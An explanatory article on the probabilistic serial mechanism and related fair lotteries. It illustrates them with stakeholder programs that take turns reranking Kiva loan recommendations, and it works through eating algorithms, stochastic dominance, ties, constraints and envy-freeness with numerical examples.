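# The probabilistic serial mechanism and other fair lotteries for choosing which agent acts

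## Sharing out the right to decide by lottery

The probabilistic serial mechanism shares indivisible things among agents by lottery. Each agent submits a ranking of the things, and the mechanism converts the rankings into each agent's chances of receiving each thing. The economists Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced it in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001).

Problems of this kind are common. Basteck's *Fair Solutions to the Random Assignment Problem* mentions housing associations that assign apartments to residents, school districts that assign seats to students, and childcare cooperatives that assign chores to their members. A lottery can also allot the right to make a decision when several agents each want to make it but only one can. This can happen, for example, on a website that recommends loans.

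### Several claims on one list

Kiva, a US nonprofit, lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers with little access to ordinary finance. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion from 2.1 million lenders to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*). A recommender system, software that predicts what a user will like, suggests loans to lenders in search results and emails, based largely on the loans each has funded before.

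A place on such a list matters to borrowers. *And the Winner Is* (Sonboli, Burke and colleagues, 2020) uses a year of Kiva data in which 116,650 of 122,464 loans raised their full amount before a 30-day deadline. The site returned the lenders' money for the rest. Sonboli and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that could put some types of loan at a growing disadvantage. Kiva aims to widen access to finance, but its staff have different ideas of what fair treatment would be. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found that employees tend to stress the concerns of whichever group they work with most closely.

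One response is to give each interest its own program. A stakeholder agent is a program that represents one interest in a system and can reorder a recommendation list in its favour. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, call it a fairness agent and describe several for Kiva, as illustrations and not as anything Kiva has committed itself to. Agent H promotes health loans, agent A promotes loans to Africa, and agent L promotes loans above $5,000. The case for L comes from Kiva's internal research: large loans often go to cooperatives and do more good locally, yet lenders tend to avoid them because one contribution makes less difference. (To say that such a program "wants" or "prefers" something means only that its scoring rule puts one option above another.)

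Each arrival of a user is an opportunity, for which the system makes one recommendation list. A decision right is the right to influence the list at one opportunity. A small example from Aird and colleagues shows how much this right can change the list. A lender has so far funded only small loans in Central America and the Middle East, and the system must choose three loans out of six. The recommender's prediction counts for 75% of a loan's final score. The agent with the decision right supplies the other 25%, giving 1 to loans it promotes and 0 to the rest. If H holds the right, a Central American health loan with a predicted score of 0.3 rises to 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475, which puts it in first place. Aird and colleagues work out the lists for H and A, and the same rule gives the list for L.

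| Who holds the decision right | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Clothing, Middle East (0.60) | Clothing, Central America, over $5,000 (0.50) | Health, Central America, tied with another clothing loan (0.30) |
| H | Health, Central America (0.475) | Clothing, Middle East (0.45) | Clothing, Central America, over $5,000 (0.375) |
| A | Clothing, Middle East (0.45) | Clothing, Central America, over $5,000 (0.375) | One of two African loans, chosen at random (0.25) |
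| L | Clothing, Central America, over $5,000 (0.625) | Clothing, Middle East (0.45) | Agriculture, Africa, over $5,000 (0.25) |

If all three agents influence the list at once and split the 25% evenly, the list consists of the large clothing loan, the Middle Eastern clothing loan and the health loan. The two African loans reach only about 0.17 each, so A has nothing on the list. Selecting one agent at a time at least gives the selected agent a visible effect. Sonboli and colleagues prefer this approach because it keeps the reorderings independent and avoids complicated interactions between their settings. Aird and colleagues allow either arrangement.

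### Why a lottery

If only one agent can hold the right to decide at each arrival, some rule has to pick that agent. A fixed order of priority would work, and Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, grant that letting people choose in order of rank is efficient, but they doubt that people would generally consider it equitable. An auction needs money, and stakeholder agents have no budgets to bid with. Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume that society often rules money out, for example in assigning students to dormitories. Taking turns gives every agent the same number of users, but users differ, so something still has to decide which agent gets which user.

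The remaining option is to decide by chance. If H and A both want the same user, any choice of winner treats them unequally, but a coin toss treats them alike until it lands. Governments have long used lotteries for such decisions. The United States assigned homestead land in Oklahoma by lottery in 1901 and radio spectrum between 1981 and 1993.

The philosopher John Broome has offered a deeper justification, which *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) summarises. On his theory, fairness requires that people's claims to a good be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A single indivisible good can't be shared this way, so a chance of getting it serves as a surrogate, and each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim. Two equal claims call for a fair coin, and a claim twice as strong calls for twice the chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood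 reject weighted lotteries for indivisible goods. Their objection matters less for the standard probabilistic serial mechanism, which treats all agents' claims as equal, than for lotteries that favour the agent with the greatest need.

The formal theory starts with Hylland and Zeckhauser, who used a simulated market in which people acquire probability shares in positions. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's later probabilistic serial mechanism needs only rankings. All agents "eat" probability at equal speed, each from its best remaining object. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) describes the mechanism as one of the most extensively studied in the literature. Recommender researchers took it up in 2020, when Sonboli and colleagues used a modified version to match reordering programs to users. Voting is another option in this setting. *Fair Agents* (Forster,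 Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes stakeholder agents built on large language models, whose lists would be combined by voting.

### Three agents and three users

Three users, u1, u2 and u3, arrive and must be matched one-to-one with the same agents, H, A and L.

An agent ranks users from highest to lowest by compatibility, a score c from 0 to 1 that measures how receptive a user is to the items the agent promotes. Sonboli and colleagues infer receptiveness from the variety in a lender's history. Someone who has funded only agriculture shows no openness to other sectors, while someone who has spread loans evenly over many sectors shows a great deal.

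Suppose u1 has made mostly small loans, in many sectors and on several continents. Suppose also that u2 often backs large cooperatives and sometimes clinics, almost always in Latin America, and that u3 funds small farms in a few regions. The following rankings are invented, but plausible for these lenders.

| Agent | Best user | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (health) | u1 | u2 | u3 |
| A (Africa) | u1 | u3 | u2 |
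| L (large loans) | u2 | u1 | u3 |

There are six ways to hand three users to three agents, and in every one of them either H or A misses u1.

A share is the probability that an agent receives a given user. A random assignment is a table of shares, with one row per agent and one column per user. Each row adds up to 1 because each agent gets exactly one user, and each column adds up to 1 because each user goes to exactly one agent. The simplest table has 1/3 in all nine cells. It treats the agents identically but ignores their preferences. A has a 1/3 share of u2, its worst user, and H has a 1/3 share of u3, its worst user. If they exchanged those two shares, both would be better off and L's shares would stay the same.

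### Rankings, utilities and stochastic dominance

This exchange clearly helps both agents. Other comparisons are harder because a row of shares is a lottery, and we can't always infer how an agent ranks lotteries over users from how it ranks the users. Three lotteries illustrate this for H, whose order is u1, u2, u3.

| Lottery | Share of u1 | Share of u2 | Share of u3 | Chance of one of the two best | Expected utility if the users are worth 100, 10, 0 | Expected utility if the users are worth 100, 80, 0 |
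|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 53 | 74 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 43 | 64 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |

The last two columns use numerical utilities. A ranking gives only the order of the users, while utilities also show how far apart they are. Expected utility is the sum of each user's utility multiplied by its share. Lottery Z is the best of the three when u2 is worth 10, because it offers the highest chance of u1 and missing u2 loses little, but it is the worst when u2 is worth 80. Both sets of numbers fit the same ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine whether H should prefer X or Z.

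Lottery X is better than lottery Y whatever the numerical values, because X is Y with a tenth of probability moved from the worst user to the best. One lottery stochastically dominates another for an agent if, for every k, it gives at least as high a chance of one of the agent's k best objects. X dominates Y because 0.5 is at least 0.4 (k = 1), 0.8 is at least 0.7 (k = 2), and both chances are 1 for k = 3. Neither X nor Z dominates the other, since Z gives a higher chance than X at k = 1 and a lower one at k = 2.

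The link with expected utility takes one line of algebra. Let the three users have utilities v₁ > v₂ > v₃, and write F₁ for the chance of the best user and F₂ for the chance of one of the two best. Then

expected utility = v₃ + (v₁ − v₂) × F₁ + (v₂ − v₃) × F₂.

Both gaps in brackets are positive, so a lottery with a higher F₁ and a higher F₂ has the higher expected utility for every set of utilities that respects the ranking. If one lottery has the higher F₁ and the other the higher F₂, either can be better for the agent, depending on the relative sizes of the gaps. Basteck therefore describes stochastic dominance as the most conservative way to extend a ranking of objects to lotteries, because it ranks one lottery above another only when the agent would prefer it under all compatible utilities.

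A lottery that uses only rankings loses information about how strongly people prefer one job to another. In an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, three people rank three jobs in the same order. Two of them value the jobs at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Since the rankings are identical, an even-handed lottery based only on rankings gives everyone a one-third chance of each job, for expected utilities of 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. All three would do better if the third person took the middle job for certain and the other two tossed a coin for the best one. This gives expected utilities of 50, 50 and 80, but finding the arrangement requires knowing the values.

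There are still reasons to ask for rankings. Basteck notes that preferences over lotteries are often hard to elicit, and that school choice systems typically ask students only to list the schools they would like. Elicitation seems easier for stakeholder agents, whose compatibility scores are already numbers, but a score of 0.8 from H and a score of 0.8 from A may come from quite different formulas. Aird and colleagues concede that treating agents' fairness scores as comparable is a somewhat strong assumption, and rankings don't require it.

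### Before and after the draw

Economists can judge a lottery ex ante, before the draw, or ex post, after it. An ex ante test applies to the shares, or to the expected utilities that follow from them. An ex post test applies to the result, and *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains that every possible result must pass it.

If H and A toss a fair coin for u1, neither has reason to prefer the other's position before the toss, because their chances are equal. Afterwards, one has u1 and the other has a user it ranks lower. Any other lottery would also leave at least one of them preferring another agent's user, because both rank u1 first and only one agent can have it. So a guarantee that none of these three agents prefers another's position can hold only before the draw.

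Under expected utility alone, fairness before the draw has no value, so there is no reason to toss the coin. If giving u1 to H and giving u1 to A are equally good outcomes overall, any lottery between them is equally good too. Anyone who thinks tossing the coin is fairer than naming H must put some value on the chance itself, as Broome does with his surrogate.

Efficiency also depends on whether a lottery is judged before or after the draw. In the example with the three jobs, the equal lottery is efficient after every draw, because people with identical rankings cannot all gain by swapping jobs, but it is inefficient before the draw, when all three would accept the other arrangement. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) argues for checking a mechanism's fairness and efficiency at both moments. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that an assignment of lotteries that is efficient before the draw,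 judged by expected utility, is also efficient after it.

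## How the probabilistic serial mechanism works

If every agent gets a 1/3 share of every user, H and A would both gain by exchanging shares. The probabilistic serial mechanism avoids this waste because each agent collects its shares starting with its top choice and working down its own ranking.

The mechanism treats each user as a supply of probability of size 1 and runs from time 0 to time 1. Each agent eats from its highest-ranked user that has any probability left, and moves on to the next one whenever that user runs out. All agents eat simultaneously at speed 1, so an agent eating alone would need the whole period to finish one user. An agent's share of a user is the amount of that user it has eaten by the end.

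### The three agents

At time 0, H and A start eating u1 and L starts eating u2. H and A finish u1 at time 1/2, when L has eaten half of u2. H ranks u2 next and joins L there, while A ranks u3 next and eats it alone. H and L finish the remaining half of u2 at time 3/4. L's second choice, u1, is gone, so H and L both move to u3. A has already eaten a quarter of u3, and the three agents finish the rest together at time 1.

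| Agent | Eats from 0 to 1/2 | Eats from 1/2 to 3/4 | Eats from 3/4 to 1 | Share of u1 | Share of u2 | Share of u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | u1 | u2 | u3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A | u1 | u3 | u3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| L | u2 | u2 | u3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Every row and every column adds up to 1, so this is a random assignment, and a single lottery over complete assignments can give each agent exactly these chances. Each agent's row stochastically dominates the equal row of thirds. L has the highest chance of getting its first choice because no other agent starts there. H and A have the same favourite and split it evenly, but only A is certain to avoid its worst user. A's second choice is the user that H and L rank last, so enough of it remains to make up the rest of A's share. Since all three eat at the same speed and each always takes the best user left, no agent would prefer another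 agent's row to its own.

*Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) works through the same pattern of rankings with houses instead of users, in an example adapted from Bogomolnaia and Moulin.

### The algorithm

Each agent keeps eating the same object until that object runs out, so a computer can jump straight from one exhaustion to the next. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism this way in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*. For n agents and m objects, it works as follows.

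1. Set the clock and all shares to 0, and the remaining amount of every object to 1.
2. Point each agent to its best object that has something left.
3. For each object with at least one agent on it, divide the remaining amount by the number of agents eating it. The result is the time the object will last. Let d be the smallest of these times.
4. Add d to each agent's share of the object it is eating, subtract what the agents ate from the remaining amounts, and move the clock forward by d.
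5. Stop if nothing is left. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the first round of the example, u1 would last 1/2 and u2 would last 1, so d = 1/2. In the second round, u2 would last (1/2)/2 = 1/4 and u3 would last 1, so d = 1/4. In the final round, u3 lasts (3/4)/3 = 1/4.

Every round uses up at least one object, so there are at most m rounds. Each agent moves down its ranking at most m times in total, so the work is roughly proportional to n × m. For a thousand agents and a thousand users, this is on the order of a million elementary operations, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

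Huang and colleagues also prove that eating is equivalent to taking turns over very small pieces. Each object is divided into T identical copies, and in each round every agent in turn picks one copy of its favorite object that has copies left. An agent's share of an object is the fraction of that object's copies it collects. Setting T to (n!)^m always works. For three agents and three users that means 216 copies of each user, but four are enough here. In the first two rounds, H and A each take two copies of u1 while L takes two of u2. In the third round, H and L take the last two copies of u2 and A takes one of u3. In the fourth, everyone takes a copy of u3. H ends with two copies of u1, one of u2 and one of u3, so its shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

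### Unequal speeds

Equal speeds give all agents equal claims. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's general procedure gives each agent its own speed function, which may vary over time as long as the agent eats exactly one unit by time 1. Suppose H eats at speed 2 until time 1/2 and then stops, while A and L eat at speed 1 throughout. H takes 2/3 of u1 before it runs out at time 1/3, then takes 1/3 of u2, completing its unit at time 1/2. The rows become H (2/3, 1/3, 0), A (1/3, 0, 2/3) and L (0, 2/3, 1/3). H no longer risks getting u3, and both other agents do worse than before. A's row gives it half of H's chance of u1 but no risk of u2, A's worst user. A now prefers H's row to its own if the gap in value between u1 and u3 is larger for A than the gap between u3 and u2.

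In a one-to-one matching, every row must still add up to 1, so a stronger claim lets an agent eat its share sooner but doesn't increase its total. When there is only one user to share, speed also affects the total. If H eats at speed 2 and A at speed 1, they finish the user at time 1/3, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Under Broome's theory, these are the right chances when one claim is twice as strong as the other.

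Unequal speeds can make the table less fair, but it is still ordinally efficient, meaning that no other table improves on it for one agent without making another worse off, judged by stochastic dominance. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that varying the speeds can produce every ordinally efficient table and no others. The probabilistic serial mechanism is the case where all speeds equal 1.

### More users, fewer users, and refusals

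The number of objects need not match the number of agents. If u3 never arrives, all three agents eat u2 after u1 runs out, and the remaining half of u2 lasts only another 1/6, until time 2/3. H and A each get 1/2 of u1 and 1/6 of u2, L gets 2/3 of u2, and each agent has a 1/3 chance of getting nobody. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* handles such cases by adding dummy objects of no value until the numbers match.

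When there are more objects (m) than agents (n), the stopping time depends on how many objects each agent may receive. If each agent can take only one, eating stops at time 1 and some probability is left uneaten. If agents can take several, as stakeholder agents usually can when many users arrive, eating continues until every object is gone, at time m/n, and each agent's row adds up to m/n.

If objects come in several copies or in fractional amounts, only the starting supplies change. Suppose u1, u2 and u3 are kinds of user, with supplies of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. H and A now finish u1 at time 3/4, H and L finish u2 at 7/8, and all three finish u3 at 1. The resulting rows are H (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), A (3/4, 0, 1/4) and L (0, 7/8, 1/8).

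*Tight Efficiency Bounds* also describes an extension by Fujishige, Sano and Zhan that puts limits on groups of objects. An object becomes unavailable as soon as any group it belongs to reaches its limit, even if some of the object is left. For example, if u1 and u2 share a household and the operator allows only one of them to receive a reordered list, the three agents reach this limit at time 1/3, when they have eaten 2/3 of u1 and 1/3 of u2. All three must then move to u3.

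An agent may also refuse objects by leaving them off its list, and it stops eating once every object on its list is gone. If A removes u2 from its list, the table stays the same, because A never reached u2. If L refuses u3, it stops eating at time 3/4 with only a 3/4 share of u2. H and A eat as before, and a quarter of u3 remains at time 1, so with probability 1/4 no agent influences u3's list.

*Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant that stops the eating slightly early. The paper places agents and objects at points in a space, and each agent ranks the objects by distance. The standard mechanism uses only these rankings, and in the worst case its expected total distance exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows like 1.054^n. Nearly all of the excess arises at the very end, when agents have to take whatever is left, so the variant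 stops at time 1 − 1/(2n). By then the n agents have eaten n − 1/2 units in total, so at least half of every object is gone, and doubling the shares gives enough to build a complete table. The worst-case factor then grows no faster than n.

Stopping early makes the lottery less fair, as the running example shows. With three agents, the clock stops at 5/6. Only one complete table fits within the doubled shares: H (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), A (1/3, 0, 2/3) and L (0, 5/6, 1/6). H and A both rank u1 first, but H is now twice as likely as A to get it.

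### Ties

So far every agent has had a strict ranking, but compatibility scores can easily tie, for example when two lenders have funded the same kinds of loan. Suppose L is indifferent between u1 and u2 and prefers both to u3, while H and A rank the users as before. The instruction to eat the best remaining user no longer determines which user L eats at time 0.

Breaking the tie arbitrarily can produce an inefficient lottery. If L starts on u2, the result is the table above. If L starts on u1, all three agents share u1 and finish it at time 1/3, and the rows are H (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), A (1/3, 0, 2/3) and L (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). L values u1 and u2 equally, but H prefers u1, so if L swapped its third of u1 for a third of u2 from H, H would be better off and L no worse off.

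Sending an agent that is indifferent between two objects to the one less in demand isn't always right. Katta and Sethuraman (2004) point out in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* that, depending on the other agents' rankings, the agent may have to eat one object, the other, or both at once. If it eats both, it can split its speed between them in infinitely many ways.

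In their repair, an agent builds up a claim on its whole top class, the remaining objects tied as its favorites, and the mechanism decides later which of those objects will meet the claim. The clock runs as long as all claims can be met together.

Checking whether the agents' claims are compatible is a network flow problem. Probability flows through pipes from a source to each agent, from each agent to every object in its top class, and from each object to a common sink. The pipe into each agent has capacity λ, the time elapsed so far. The pipe out of each object has capacity 1, and the pipes in between have no limit. The claims are compatible as long as the network can carry λ units through every agent, so the clock must stop at the largest λ for which this is possible.

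A group of agents reaches its limit when λ equals the number of objects in the group's top classes divided by the number of agents. The group with the smallest ratio is the bottleneck, and its ratio is the time when the first objects run out. The ratios for the example with the tie are as follows.

| Group of agents | Users in their top classes | Users per agent |
|---|---|---|
| L alone | u1, u2 | 2 |
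| H alone, or A alone | u1 | 1 |
| L with H, or L with A | u1, u2 | 1 |
| H, A and L | u1, u2 | 2/3 |
| H and A | u1 | 1/2 |

H and A are the bottleneck, so at time 1/2 they each receive half of u1. L has a claim of 1/2 on its top class, which must now come from u2 because u1 is gone. L keeps this claim and H joins it at u2, which runs out when 1/2 + 2λ = 1, where λ now measures the time since u1 ran out. This gives λ = 1/4, and the rest goes as before. The final table is the same as when L starts on u2, but this method doesn't require choosing how to break the tie.

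Katta and Sethuraman prove that their extension is efficient and envy-free, like the original. It needs more computation because it must solve a flow problem with a varying parameter at each exhaustion. With n nodes and m pipes, the fastest method they cite solves this problem in time on the order of n × m × log(n²/m), and there are at most as many exhaustions as objects.

### A definition without eating

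Bogomolnaia (2015), in *Random assignment*, showed that the same table can also be defined without the eating procedure. The definition uses each agent's total share of the objects in its k best classes, for every k. Three agents with strict rankings of three users produce nine totals, which are the same chances that stochastic dominance compares. One table ranks above another in the leximin order if its smallest total is larger or, if the smallest totals are equal, its second smallest is larger, and so on. The probabilistic serial table is the unique best table in this order.

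| Table of shares | The nine numbers, sorted |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| u2 to L for certain, a fair coin between H and A for u1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1/3 in every cell | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 |

In the running example, no other table can do as well. H and A both rank u1 first, so their shares of u1 add up to at most 1, and the smallest number can't exceed 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if H and A each get exactly half of u1, which leaves none for L. H's chance of getting one of its two best users is then 1/2 plus its share of u2, and L's chance of getting its best user is L's share of u2. These two chances add up to at most 3/2, so the smaller is at most 3/4. It reaches 3/4 only if H gets a quarter of u2 and L gets three quarters. Each agent's remaining probability goes to u3.

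The numbers in the coin-toss table have a larger sum than those in the probabilistic serial table, 7.5 against 7.25, but the leximin order compares the lowest chances first, regardless of the sum. Bogomolnaia's result also covers ties and fractional supplies, so Katta and Sethuraman's flows can be seen as a way to compute the leximin-best table when agents are indifferent between some objects.

### Constraints

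An operator may want to rule out some tables, and the simplest rules for doing so set a minimum. *The Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms with Minimum Quotas* (2020) considers students who choose among projects, some of which need a minimum number of participants. The students eat freely until the time left is just enough to fill all the minimums, and then they can eat only from projects that are still short. If three students all prefer a large project P, but project Q needs at least one of them, they eat P until time 2/3 and then switch to Q, so each student has a 2/3 chance of P and a 1/3 chance of Q.

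Other constraints are harder to respect, because a partly filled table can satisfy every rule and still be impossible to complete without breaking one. *The vigilant eating rule* (Aziz and Brandl, 2022) gives an example in which agents 1 and 2 both prefer object a to object b, and each must receive one object. Agent 1's share of a plus agent 2's share of b may be at most 1/2. Under ordinary eating, each agent has half of a at time 1/2 and neither has any of b, so the sum is 1/2. But agent 2 must then take half of b, which brings the sum to 1.

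Aziz and Brandl's vigilant eating rule lets an agent keep eating an object only while the shares eaten so far can still be completed to a permissible table. Each row and column adds up to 1, so agent 1's share of a equals agent 2's share of b, and neither can exceed 1/4. Agent 1 therefore switches to b at time 1/4. Agent 2 keeps eating a until a runs out at time 3/4, then joins agent 1 on b. Agent 1 ends up with (1/4, 3/4) and agent 2 with (3/4, 1/4). Agent 1 would prefer agent 2's row, but the constraint is not symmetric between the agents, and no rule can prevent envy under every constraint.

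When any mixture of two permissible tables is also permissible, vigilant eating produces the leximin-best permissible table, as Bogomolnaia's definition would suggest. Otherwise, the outcome can depend on the order in which the rule considers the agents. The rule handles ties. Without constraints, it reduces to the probabilistic serial mechanism, or to Katta and Sethuraman's extension if there are ties. It takes at most n × m rounds, each of which requires solving linear programs. This is fast when a moderate number of linear inequalities describes the permissible tables, but can be prohibitively slow when the tables form a long list of separate assignments.

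## Envy-freeness in expectation

When H, A and L eat at equal speed, none of them would prefer another agent's row of shares to its own. Economists call this property envy-freeness. The probabilistic serial mechanism guarantees it for any rankings, provided that all agents eat at equal speed and no outside constraint interferes with the eating.

### The definition

Let T(i, j, k) be agent j's total share of agent i's k best objects. A random assignment is envy-free in expectation if

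T(i, i, k) ≥ T(i, j, k) for all agents i and j and every k.

In other words, agent i's row stochastically dominates every other row under i's own ranking. The condition concerns shares, so it applies only before the draw.

Basteck notes that an assignment with this property has no envy under any utility function that fits the agents' rankings. This direction of the equivalence holds because a row that stochastically dominates another has at least as high an expected utility under every such function.

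For the other half, suppose the condition fails at some k, so that T(i, j, k) exceeds T(i, i, k) by an amount d. Let i's utilities have a gap of 1 between its k-th and (k+1)-th objects and a tiny gap ε between every other pair of neighbouring objects. With n objects there are n − 2 tiny gaps, and each lowers i's value for j's row, relative to its own, by at most ε. So i values j's row more than its own by at least d − (n − 2)ε, which is positive when ε is small enough. Therefore i envies j under some utility function that fits i's ranking.

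The table in which H ate at double speed and stopped at time 1/2 has such a failure, since A's chance of u1 is 1/3 and H's is 2/3. Whether A envies H depends on how highly A values u3, which can't be inferred from A's ranking.

### Why the probabilistic serial mechanism is envy-free

Bogomolnaia and Moulin established the result. For any agent i and any k, let t be the time when the last of i's k best objects runs out, or the end of the eating if some remain. Until t, at least one of these objects is available, and i always eats its best available object, so i eats only from these k objects. Since i eats at speed 1, it collects exactly t units of them. Every other agent also eats at speed 1, so none can have eaten more than t units of them by time t, and no one eats any of them after t. Hence T(i, j, k) ≤ t = T(i, i, k).

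The running example has six cases to check, since each agent can compare rows at k = 1 and k = 2. (At k = 3, every total is 1.)

| Agent judging | Its k best users | Time when they run out | H's total | A's total | L's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | u1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| H | u1, u2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| A | u1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A | u1, u3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| L | u2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
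| L | u2, u1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In each line, the judging agent's own total equals the time in the third column, and no other total is higher, though some are equal. L eats none of u1, but its total for u1 and u2 together equals H's because both agents eat only from that pair until time 3/4.

### Weaker guarantees

Equal treatment of equals requires only that agents with the same ranking get the same row. Envy-freeness implies it, because if two agents have the same ranking, each one's row must dominate the other's, so their totals agree at every k and the rows are identical. The converse is false. H, A and L have three different rankings, so equal treatment of equals allows any table for them, including one that gives u1 to H for certain.

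Weak envy-freeness requires that no agent's row be dominated by another agent's row, unless the two rows are identical. It allows pairs of rows that are not ordered by either agent's ranking. The table with the double-speed H is weakly envy-free, because A's row gives a lower chance of A's best user than H's row but a higher chance of one of A's two best users. For each pair of agents, weak envy-freeness requires that the first not envy the second under at least one utility function that fits the first agent's ranking, while full envy-freeness requires this under all such functions.

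Another standard is that each agent should do at least as well as under an equal split, where everyone has a 1/n share of every object. Envy-freeness implies this. In an envy-free table, agent i's total share of its k best objects is at least as high as any other agent's total share of those objects, so it is at least the average over all n agents. Each object's shares add up to 1, so that average is k/n. Every agent therefore has at least a k/n chance of getting one of its k best objects. H's chances, for example, are 1/2 and 3/4, above the minimums of 1/3 and 2/3.

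A table can meet this bound and still give some agents good reason for envy. In Basteck's example, four agents share four objects, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 ranks them in alphabetical order, and the others do the same except that agent 2 prefers b to a, agent 3 prefers c to b, and agent 4 prefers d to c. Each agent starts with a quarter of each object, and agent 1 then trades with each of the others. It gives agent 2 a quarter of b for a quarter of a, agent 3 a quarter of c for a quarter of b, and agent 4 a quarter of d for a quarter of c. Everyone does at least as well as before, but agent 1 now has half of a, while agents 3 and 4, who also rank a first, have only a quarter each.

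Accepting one of the weaker standards doesn't make it easier to elicit honest rankings. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that no strategy-proof mechanism can be ordinally efficient and also satisfy either weak envy-freeness or the equal-split bound.

### Unequal claims

The proof is easy to adapt to agents that eat at different constant speeds until nothing is left. Suppose agent i eats at speed s and agent j at speed r, and let t be the time at which i's k best objects have all run out. By then i has eaten s × t of those objects and j at most r × t, so i's total divided by s is at least as large as j's total divided by r. Each agent therefore likes its own row at least as much as any other agent's, once each row is divided by its agent's speed.

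Suppose H eats at speed 2, A and L eat at speed 1, and each agent may receive several users. The agents finish eating at time 3/4.

| Agent | Share of u1 | Share of u2 | Share of u3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2/3 | 4/9 | 7/18 | 3/2 |
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 5/12 | 3/4 |
| L | 0 | 5/9 | 7/36 | 3/4 |
| Half of H's row | 1/3 | 2/9 | 7/36 | 3/4 |

A would prefer H's row to its own, since H has more of u1, more of u1 and u3 together, and more users overall. L would too, unless it values u2 far above the other users, because H has much more of u1 and only slightly less of u2. Neither A nor L would prefer half of H's row to its own. L's total for its two best users is 5/9, equal to half of H's total.

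This matches how *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) redefines envy for unequal entitlements, so that an agent with half of another's entitlement envies the other agent only if that agent's allocation is worth more than twice its own. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) uses eating at different speeds to achieve this weighted envy-freeness before the draw.

Heo (2011), in *Probabilistic assignment of objects*, studies the related case where agents must receive different numbers of objects. Each agent eats at a speed proportional to the number of objects it must receive, so they all finish together. The rows are envy-free once each is divided by that number.

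Speeds work differently when every agent must end up with exactly one object, because a fast agent has to stop early. The double-speed H never envies A or L, since at every moment it has eaten at least as much as they have. A may envy H, but for every k, A's chance of getting one of its k best users is at least half of H's chance of getting one of those users. In the example, A's chance of getting u1 is exactly half of H's.

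### Rules that share the property

Many rules are envy-free. The equal split is one, because it gives every agent the same row. Economists have found several sets of conditions that, together with envy-freeness, only the probabilistic serial mechanism satisfies.

One of them needs no separate condition against envy. *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism* (Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues, 2014) defines an agent's surplus at an object as its chance of getting that object or one it ranks higher. A table is ordinally fair if, whenever an agent has a positive share of an object, no other agent has a lower surplus at that object. The equal split fails this test. L has a third of u1 and a third of u2, which it ranks higher, so its surplus at u1 is 2/3. H ranks u1 first, so its surplus there is only 1/3.

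Ordinal fairness also rules out giving all of u2 to L while H and A toss a coin for u1, because L's surplus at u2 would be 1 and H's only 1/2. A fixed order of priority fails too, because if H picks first and takes u1, H's surplus at u1 is 1 and A's is 0.

Heo proves that only the probabilistic serial table passes by first turning any table into an eating schedule. Each agent eats down its ranking at speed 1, spending time on each object equal to its share of it. In the equal-split table, H eats u1 from 0 to 1/3, while L starts on u2 and eats u1 from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent's surplus at an object is the time when it has finished with that object and everything it ranks higher. Ordinal fairness therefore means that nobody keeps eating an object after another agent has moved past it. If all of the supply is shared out, agents leave an object only when it has run out, so the schedule is the one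 the probabilistic serial mechanism produces.

If there are more objects than agents and each agent takes only one, some supply stays uneaten, so a further condition is needed. A table is non-wasteful if, whenever an agent has a positive share of an object, everything it ranks higher has been used up. Suppose four users arrive for three agents and the operator withdraws one user before running the mechanism. The result is ordinally fair, but it is wasteful if some agent ranks the missing user above one it might receive. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the probabilistic serial mechanism is the only rule that is both ordinally fair and non-wasteful.

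The other characterisation starts from efficiency and envy-freeness, which are enough to determine the table for H, A and L. H and A both rank u1 first, so they must have equal shares of it. L can't have any of u1 in an efficient table, because it could trade that share to H or A for some of u2, so H and A get half each. H and L have the same two best users, so their totals for that pair must be equal. A can't have any of u2, its worst user, because it could swap that share for some of H's u3. This leaves 1/4 of u2 for H and 3/4 for L, as in the eating procedure.

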